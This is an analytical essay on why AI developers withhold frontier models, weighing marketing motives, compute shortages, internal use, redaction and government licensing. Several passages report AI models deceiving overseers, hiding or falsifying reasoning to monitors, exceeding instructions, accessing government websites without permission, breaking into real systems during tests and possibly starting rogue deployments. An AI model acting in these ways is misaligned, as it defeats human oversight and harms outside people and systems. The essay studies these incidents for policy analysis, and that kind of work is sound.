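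Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile even if the repair programme is never finished, because every flaw that users have patched stays closed after the rival's release. But once repairs have stalled and a substitute is public, withholding the model longer mostly delays defenders outside the programme. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports might have gained more from a few paid colleagues than from free use of the model.

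## Withholding as marketing

Anyone who announces that a product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Reporters repeat the claim for free, and most customers can't buy the product to check it. François Chollet called the GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt in 2019. Critics made the same accusation about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, when far more money was at stake.

### What the company could gain

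Publicity of this kind can win large customers. In March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One file described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies, at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, where guests would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan describes the retreat as part of Anthropic's effort to sell its models to large companies. Anthropic evidently knew that exclusive access appeals to people who sign large contracts.

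A frightening announcement can also impress investors. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for expected stock-market listings. In an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Bloomberg's Emily Chang mentioned a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. An announcement that raised that valuation by just 0.1% would add almost $1 billion.

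Fear may also lead to rules that protect established companies. Anthropic had annualized sales of $19 billion early in 2026, according to The Information. If a new law required $50 million of safety testing a year, the testing would cost Anthropic about 0.3% of its sales, but would cost a start-up with sales of $100 million half of them.

In 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree that talk of AI's dangers is self-serving, because it makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had not supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, until lawmakers exempted all but the biggest AI laboratories. The exemption spares start-ups but not Anthropic, so the company's support for the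 law is poor evidence that it plans to keep rivals out. Anthropic could still favor other rules that protect it from competitors.

### Who made the accusation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "fear-based marketing" in April 2026 in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors and would benefit if customers stopped believing that Anthropic had a better model.

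Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's former chief AI scientist, was blunter. Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes his post on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, and argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, which gives him a reason to play down a striking result from one. But French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also accepts that they are superhuman at some coding.

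LeCun accused Anthropic of deluding itself, which is a charge of exaggeration rather than cynical marketing, because people who delude themselves believe what they say. Altman's phrase is more ambiguous, because a company can sincerely fear its product and still use that fear to sell it.

LeCun was replying to a post by AISLE about its tests of small models. AISLE sells a rival bug-hunting system and could win customers who decided they didn't need Mythos Preview. LeCun's post reported no new tests, so anyone who had already considered AISLE's results had little reason to change their mind again.

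The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, gave a more mixed verdict. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", citing the AI and cybersecurity expert Heidy Khlaaf. He also quoted a friend in cybersecurity who asked under what conditions the model had found flaws and how much humans had helped. But Marcus thought that even an unreliable model could cause widespread damage, and he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint".

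Marcus drew his main conclusion from the uncertainty. He argued that without government oversight, the public depends on individual chief executives, and that some of Anthropic's competitors might well have released such a model. A friend who read his draft added that nobody can tell real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. Marcus has called for an international AI agency since 2023, so the episode suited his existing position too.

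### Benefit, motive and falsehood

The marketing charge often treats three claims as one: that the company benefits from its warning, that it issued the warning in order to benefit, and that the danger is not real. The second claim does not follow from the first, and the third does not follow from the second.

Anthropic benefited from the headlines, but we can't infer its motive from them, because an honest warning about a powerful model produces the same headlines as a cynical one.

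A company that withholds a model for selfish reasons may still be right that the model is dangerous, just as a locksmith who talks about burglaries to sell locks may be describing real ones. A company that wants publicity even has some reason to prefer a true warning, because outsiders may eventually test the model and embarrass the company if it made the danger up.

The same reasoning applies to the critics. Altman and AISLE both stood to gain from doubts about Mythos Preview, but that doesn't make the doubts wrong.

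Still, a company's warning about its own model deserves less weight if the company benefits from giving it. When companies profit from warnings, some will issue them about harmless models, and a listener can't immediately tell which warnings those are.

### How far to believe an announcement

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much less weight the announcement deserves. A listener multiplies the odds that the claim is true by how many times likelier the announcement would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the listener starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a model is dangerous. If a company is twice as likely to announce a danger when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

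Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the model. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous. If the test flags this model, the odds that it is dangerous rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If it doesn't, the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from the announcement.

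The figure of "twice as likely" depends on the share of companies that warn for publicity. Suppose an honest company announces a danger in 80% of cases where the danger is real and, by mistake, in 10% of cases where it isn't. A company seeking publicity announces a danger in 80% of cases whether or not it is real. If three in seven companies are seeking publicity, an announcement is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

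| Share of companies that are promoters | Belief after the announcement | If the independent test also warns | If the test does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 99% | 47% |
| Three in seven | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| All | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Once the independent test indicates danger, someone who trusts every company and someone who trusts none differ by only nine percentage points in how likely they think it is that the model is dangerous. They can agree that it probably is without settling the argument about motives. Marcus's friend was right that outsiders can rarely establish the motive, but wrong that this prevents them from finding out whether the danger is real.

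The calculation works only if the test is independent of the announcement. Newspaper reports that repeat the company's figures don't change the odds, however many there are. AISI's simulated break-ins were much better evidence because AISI designed and ran them itself.

### What withholding costs

A company that gives up money by withholding a model may be more believable than one that only says the model is dangerous. The economist Michael Spence analyzed such costly signals in 1973, with education as his example. In his model, some workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each year of it costs the less productive workers 1 unit and the more productive ones half a unit. Employers pay 2 units to anyone with enough years of education and 1 to everyone else.

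If employers require a year and a half of education, studying costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the less productive ones 1.5. Studying earns either group an extra 1, so only the more productive workers do it, and employers can tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between one and two years works, but if employers ask for only half a year, everyone studies and employers can't tell who is more productive. A signal must therefore cost enough to deter the people who would use it to mislead.

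For a company that cares only about profit, withholding a model has a similar structure. Let *G* be what it gains from publicity, *S* the sales it loses by withholding, and *L* the losses it would itself expect from releasing a dangerous model, such as lawsuits and departing customers. A company with a harmless model withholds it if *G* > *S*. One with a dangerous model withholds it if *G* + *L* > *S*. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when

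*G* < *S* < *G* + *L*.

Anthropic has published no figure for *S*, so this example is rough. If general access to Mythos Preview had raised sales of $19 billion a year by 10%, withholding it for the nine weeks before Claude Fable 5 came out would have cost about $330 million in sales. The table combines this estimate with invented figures, including publicity worth $200 million.

| Situation | Lost sales | Own losses from a dangerous release | Company with a harmless model | Company with a dangerous model |
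|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare computers, company pays for much of the harm | $330 million | $300 million | Releases | Withholds |
| Hardly any spare computers | $50 million | $300 million | Withholds | Withholds |
| Spare computers, strangers bear the harm | $330 million | $50 million | Releases | Releases |

Outsiders learn something from a company's decision to withhold only in the first situation. If the publicity also adds $1 billion to the company's value, they learn nothing there either, because both companies withhold. In the last situation, a selfish company releases even a dangerous model, so a company that withholds one is accepting a loss to protect strangers. Outsiders can credit it with that only if they know roughly how much it gave up.

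Amodei told Bloomberg in June that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially. This is plausible, though he has more reason than anyone to say it. He also said that Anthropic had lost several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue, by cutting off access to its models in China. If so, the company has given up large sums before, but for a different reason.

Partner access reduced the cost to Anthropic of withholding the model. The company charged Project Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage, equal to only about two days of its sales at the rate reported early in the year. Free usage costs the company less than its list price, and it introduces the model to some of the world's largest software buyers.

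Frightening the public can also harm a company. Governments read the warnings too, and in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. In August, Willison (2026) quoted Amodei, who accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed a general distrust of companies and governments more than warnings from AI leaders. Amodei also rejected advice to run a glossy, positive advertising campaign. Whatever the cause, a company that uses fear as marketing risks adding to public hostility, which could hurt its sales.

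### Was Anthropic short of computers?

A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic lacked the server capacity to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the company's capacity was not keeping up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on several people with knowledge of the matter, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity.

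Anthropic's leaked draft supports this explanation. In it, the company wrote that Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become "much more efficient" before any general release, according to The Information. Amodei later attributed the general shortage to unexpected growth. Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. He said that buying more capacity might take "a month or two", which roughly matches the nine weeks between the announcement and the release of Fable 5.

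But the same draft contained the security argument. Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and planned to give defenders early access so they could prepare. Nolan reported this on 26 March, nearly two weeks before the official announcement and before the Financial Times report. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the security argument in April to excuse a shortage that reporters had discovered. The draft is weaker evidence of sincerity than a private message would be, because Anthropic wrote it for publication.

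If a shortage of computers were the only reason for withholding the unrestricted model, Anthropic would have sold it as soon as it could run it for everyone. But in June it sold the public only the filtered version, Fable 5. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 had the same price, less than half that of Mythos Preview. A shortage can't explain why the public could buy only Fable 5.

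The restriction continued as prices fell further. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview did. Only vetted security professionals and life scientists can use it.

A shortage probably helps to explain why the public had no Mythos-class model in April and May, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic continued to restrict the model's hacking ability afterwards. In April, Anthropic most likely had two reasons, the shortage and concern about danger, and either might have been enough to prevent a general release. Withholding the model was a weak signal of danger at that point, because the company had few sales to lose, but a stronger one from June onwards.

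The shortage also weakens part of the charge that withholding is marketing. A company that can't serve its existing customers gains little by attracting more right away. Publicity could still help it with investors, governments or future customers, so critics who accept the shortage should focus on those groups.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld a model for a much less flattering reason. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further directions.

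Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's skill, which a buyer could take as a recommendation. OpenAI's statement mostly described defects that would not attract buyers, such as deceiving people and exceeding instructions. It was partly flattering, since Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement in working without human help.

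OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. If an AI agent ignores its limits while working on a customer's files, the customer may leave or sue. In the signalling example, this makes *L* large. If a criminal used Mythos Preview to attack a stranger's computer, the victim would find it much harder to make Anthropic pay. OpenAI's decision is therefore easier to believe without assuming that the company cares about outsiders, but it is also weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger that falls only on outsiders.

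The delay may have done OpenAI little commercial harm. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had new products to buy. The publicity also had some value. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, when Altman was also due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jain used the occasion to say that the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, whereas a company launching a publicity campaign would usually announce the news itself.

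OpenAI had already warned about its own model's power. In August, four months after Altman's remark about fear-based marketing, it paused some work on models after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the company had paused certain training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, to improve model isolation and monitoring. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

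A critic could also call this fear-based marketing. But OpenAI more likely found real problems, since it was responding to specific incidents and stopped work that it needed for future products. Anyone who accepts that explanation for OpenAI should consider it for Anthropic too. In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. A company that relied on fear alone would be unlikely to say this, though reassurance also helps a company that is about to sell shares.

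### Signs of caution and signs of promotion

Outsiders can look for conduct that a company seeking publicity would be reluctant to imitate. A serious tone and a long safety report are poor signs because any company can produce them. The signs below are more useful, and outsiders can check most of them without access to a company's private messages.

| Caution | Promotion | Anthropic and Mythos Preview |
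|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test the model and publish what they find | The company's own figures are the only evidence | Caution: AISI published its own tests |
| The company publishes reassuring results as well | It publishes only alarming ones | Caution: it rated catastrophic risks as low |
| The restriction covers the dangerous ability and continues when the company could profit by ending it | The restriction ends as soon as the company can serve more customers | Caution: the public got only the filtered model |
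| The company says in advance what would end the restriction | It leaves the restriction open-ended | Mixed: it asked for better safeguards but named no test or date |
| The company estimates how much harm it expects | It says only that the harm could be severe | Promotion: it gave no estimate |

These signs favor caution as the main explanation for Anthropic's conduct, without excluding a wish for publicity. Anthropic could easily have improved the last two by publishing an estimate of the expected harm. A modest figure would have made its warning less dramatic, and critics could have criticized the company if the figure was too high. A promoter has good reason to avoid both outcomes, so a company that wants people to believe its warning should publish an estimate.

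## Secrecy, unequal access and use inside the company

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it still published a system card of more than 240 pages describing the model's abilities, tests and faults. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. Withholding a model and withholding information about it are separate decisions, and a good reason to withhold the model is often a poor reason to withhold the information.

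People who accept that a model is dangerous may still object to what happens after the company withholds it. The company keeps using the model and chooses who else may use it, and outsiders can't check its reasons.

### When information is dangerous

The system card included findings unfavorable to Anthropic. The company rated the risk from the model acting against its developers' wishes as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also described problems in its safety processes that it had noticed only after staff began using the model. The day after publication, it corrected several errors, including a quotation credited to Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can catch such errors only in what a company publishes.

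*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known account of when publication does harm. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Some of its categories fit AI models well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is enough to help someone even without the details. An attention hazard arises when people draw notice to something already available. OpenAI probably created an attention hazard in 2019, since press coverage of GPT-2 seems to have prompted the amateur interest in misusing it.

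A description of an unpatched software flaw is a clear data hazard, because a criminal who reads it can attack people the same day. Anthropic therefore had good reason in April to withhold the details of nearly all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The hazard shrinks as users install patches, so the secrecy should be temporary.

The same excuse doesn't cover everything Anthropic left out. The company did not publish how often untrained users failed to get an exploit from the model, or how much harm it expected a general release to do. Neither figure would help anyone break into a computer, so keeping them secret only prevented people from checking the argument.

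Descriptions of how a safeguard fails are the hardest to decide whether to publish, because outsiders need them to judge the safeguard but an attacker could use them to get around it. A company can often publish the totals and keep the examples private. If it reported that its monitor missed 8 of 20 harmful actions, the public would learn a lot about how reliable the monitor is, with very little disclosed that would help an attacker evade it.

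Bostrom also described competitiveness hazards, in which disclosing information, such as a new training method, would strengthen a rival of whoever holds it. This is a normal reason for a business to keep a secret, but the harm falls on the company, so it deserves less weight than a danger to the public when the company is asking the public to trust its judgment.

### The company goes on using the model

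*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. According to the sources, some of the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had at times hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

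The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. But Anthropic did not dispute the general concern. Its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

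Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep their best models for internal use only. That would make sense if the main danger came from criminals among the customers, but much less sense if the danger is that nobody can control the model, because the company may use it to work on its own code, its security and its next model.

The running example shows why deciding whether to release a model doesn't settle whether the company should use it internally. Suppose the company's own use over the two periods carries an expected loss of 2 units, whether or not it releases the model. Waiting to learn the truth is then worth 0.85 instead of 2.85, releasing now is worth −1 instead of 1, and never releasing is worth −2 instead of 0. Waiting is still better than releasing now by 1.85, so the internal risk doesn't affect the choice between them. But unless the company gets at least 2 units of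 benefit from using the model itself, it should stop using it, and perhaps should not have trained it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' wishes, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. Withholding a model therefore leaves most of that risk in place. It does far more to reduce misuse by outsiders, which was Anthropic's main concern with Mythos Preview.

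Some harm has already come from models the public could not use, or from versions without the safeguards that public versions have. The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, which was then normal for such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had four incidents of its own, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access, and they broke into real systems.

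Employees and contractors may also face fewer restrictions than customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats for the next eleven months. Whether or not any contractor took advantage of this, stricter rules on public release would not have closed the gap.

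METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has studied internal use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

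METR deliberately did not tie the assessment to product launches. A launch is a poor time for a first check on internal risk, because by then staff may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company officially announced it. Some models never launch. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to sell. A company may keep such a model to itself for ordinary reasons, such as running costs, but outsiders can't use a launch date to tell when the risk began.

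Anthropic reviews models before wide internal use, as it did for 24 hours with Mythos Preview, but critics want a binding rule. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained in October that the compliance framework Anthropic had added alongside its main safety policy contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value while testing methods are changing quickly, but it also lets a company under pressure to finish its next model shorten the review, and outsiders may not find out.

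### Who gets access and who chooses

Anthropic alone chose the first partners for Project Glasswing, which had grown to roughly 200 organizations by June. Partners were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work. This weakens the charge of favoritism, because a partner could not lawfully use the model to design a better product than those of its excluded competitors.

The choice of partners makes sense for the stated purpose, since repairing an operating system protects everyone who uses it. But large companies are also easier to find, vet and sign contracts with. Even the founder of curl never received the access he had been offered, though someone else scanned his code for him. The maintainers of less famous programs had less chance of such help. Leaving them out was unfair to them and weakened the security benefit of the head start.

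Admitting everyone with a good claim to access would make a leak more likely. Suppose each organization has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then about 22% with 50 organizations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic had a leak through a contractor within weeks of the announcement. A small first group is therefore easy to justify. A larger group is less dangerous than these figures suggest when the company hosts the model, because it can close a leaking account, though the intruder keeps anything already obtained.

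The developer usually benefits most from a withheld model. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An academic who had worked on the problem for decades could not have bought the same help. Some of the people Mills interviewed still favor keeping the strongest models inside the top companies, which could offer outsiders the benefits through products for science, mathematics and business. Outsiders would then depend on a few executives to decide which problems deserve the best tools.

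A developer can also use a withheld model to build a stronger one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up this work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double their earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up.

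At twice the old rate, six months of work produce as much progress as a year did before. By METR's guess, AI accounts for nearly five of the six extra months. The gain from AI would be about one and a half months at the lower rate and nearly ten at the higher. Some of this help comes from models that rivals can also buy, so these figures are upper limits on the advantage from withheld models. Even so, a developer that keeps its best model private for half a year may end up further ahead of its competitors, including any that are more careful.

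This advantage gives the developer a selfish reason, besides the publicity, to keep a restriction in place. That is a reason for someone else to review who gets access. Fairness still doesn't justify selling a dangerous model, because an open release would share the advantage with criminals too.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published on 20 October 2026, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers had an unusually good view of Anthropic's reasoning because they read the internal version of the Risk Report, which contains material that Anthropic removed from the public one.

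Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do more harm. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards.

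A company can mislead readers unintentionally when it withholds examples for safety. Suppose a monitor catches 12 of 20 harmful actions, and the company publishes ten of them as examples. It leaves out most of the failures because they would show how to avoid the monitor. If nine of the ten published examples are catches, readers will think the monitor works 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The failures are the most hazardous examples to publish and also the most informative, so leaving them out for safety makes the company look better than it is.

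The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR. To Anthropic's credit, it removed nothing from the review and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the company could have removed any part of the review or vetoed it, in which case readers would have seen none of it.

METR had better access in its next study but could publish less freely. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

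Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private numbers, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but misleading about how close the company was to the threshold.

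In April, Anthropic's policy included a threshold at which AI would compress two years of research progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster AI development endangers everyone, as Anthropic argues, the second reason concerns public safety as well as competition. But both reasons justify the same deletions, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for the public's sake and how much for its own.

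METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* judged the redactions in a later report against four criteria. Having someone outside the company read the full text and rule on the redactions is a workable compromise, though its value depends on who the reviewer is.

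Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these would often have to withdraw from an audit.

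METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It took no payment for the autumn study, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and its October verdict was not favorable either. But Gyges is right about authority. In the spring study of four companies, METR let any participant leave without telling the public, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing bad results. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on deletions.

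Even an evaluator with full authority would need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. An auditor can compare a bank's accounts with its cash, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator ends up offering a private judgment about the company's private judgment. If Cotra is right, the public needs to see more of the evidence, because a trusted evaluator's opinion can't fully substitute for seeing it.

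### The government as judge

A government can order a company to open its files, and it may know things about foreign attackers that no company does. The United States began to judge model releases in June 2026, when an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

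On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the combination as a licensing system in practice. After seeing a rival lose its main product for almost three weeks, a developer is unlikely to regard the next government request as voluntary.

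OpenAI received such a request for its model GPT-5.6 and limited the release. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report in The Verge that the company would first offer the model to a small group of business customers, whom the administration would approve case by case. Officials thus took over the choice of partners, which Anthropic had made itself for Project Glasswing. A business they rejected would have been even less sure whom to ask for a reason.

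The Fable 5 case also suggests that officials can judge marginal risk badly, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the tasks that had prompted the order. Anthropic was the company under restriction, so its finding needs an independent check, but the government could have made the same comparison before ordering the withdrawal. A published rule requiring officials to test the models already on sale first would have exposed the problem quickly.

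No such rule was available to the public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration would not disclose how the framework worked. Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, since developers could train their models on the answers. But officials could, without helping criminals, publish what kinds of danger they test for, what result leads to a restriction, how long the restriction lasts and who signs the order.

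*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises a more political fear, that a government able to hold up a release could also press a company to change how its model describes migration, race or the government itself. The article offers no evidence that this has happened and argues only that nobody can show it hasn't. That argument has the same weakness as "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous". The possibility of such pressure is still a good reason to demand published criteria, because an official who had to cite a cyber or biological test result could not easily use the power to delay releases for other purposes.

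### Remedies

Toh and Jain compare three groups that could decide who may use a model. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent checks their judgment. Regulators have more authority, but they are slow and tend to base rules on coarse measures, such as the amount of computing used in training. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each model against published criteria. It would assess the model's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest of these four assessments would determine the level of access.

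Published criteria would help excluded users most. If a company states that it admits maintainers of software with at least a million users, a rejected maintainer whose software has two million can point out the mistake. Vague criteria, such as "trusted organizations", leave applicants with nothing to dispute. Under the strictest-assessment rule, a model that is alarming in one field would become hard to get for users in every other field. A filter on requests in the dangerous field, like the one on Fable 5, would often restrict fewer people.

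Restrictions on information need expiry dates as much as restrictions on models do. A company could promise to publish the details of a flaw some months after a fix is available, as security researchers already do. It might release commercially sensitive evidence after a year, when rivals will probably have caught up. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its write-ups in April, and could do the same for deleted passages. Readers could then check that the company had not changed the passages before releasing them.

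Outside testing can reveal what a company has missed, and so can preparing for it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. It noticed more transcripts with internet access only while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Testing also carries risks, as AISI's 9 bad runs out of 43 show, so outside testers need secure facilities as well as access. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

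A check within the company can help only if someone uses it. *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of its board, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. This kind of power would be more useful if the review started automatically, for example whenever a company raises its estimate of risk, as Anthropic did in August when it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

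In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

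The waiting period and the power over training would apply before any release, so they address risks inside the company that withholding a model does not. A 60-day wait would let evaluators examine a model while its influence on its successor is still small. The wait would achieve little if evaluators learned nothing in that time, and the developer would need rules about what staff may do with the model meanwhile.

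Critics attacked Anthropic's proposals from opposite directions. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The month before, safety advocates had complained that a confidential bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was too weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the main rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

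Both complaints could be right, since a law can burden small rivals with paperwork and still require little of the company that proposed it. The leaked standard for blocking a model was high. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview as low, so the government probably could not have blocked its release under this standard, even though Anthropic itself chose to withhold it. The November plan goes further by giving the government power over training, but its effect would depend on how much evidence the government needs before it can act.

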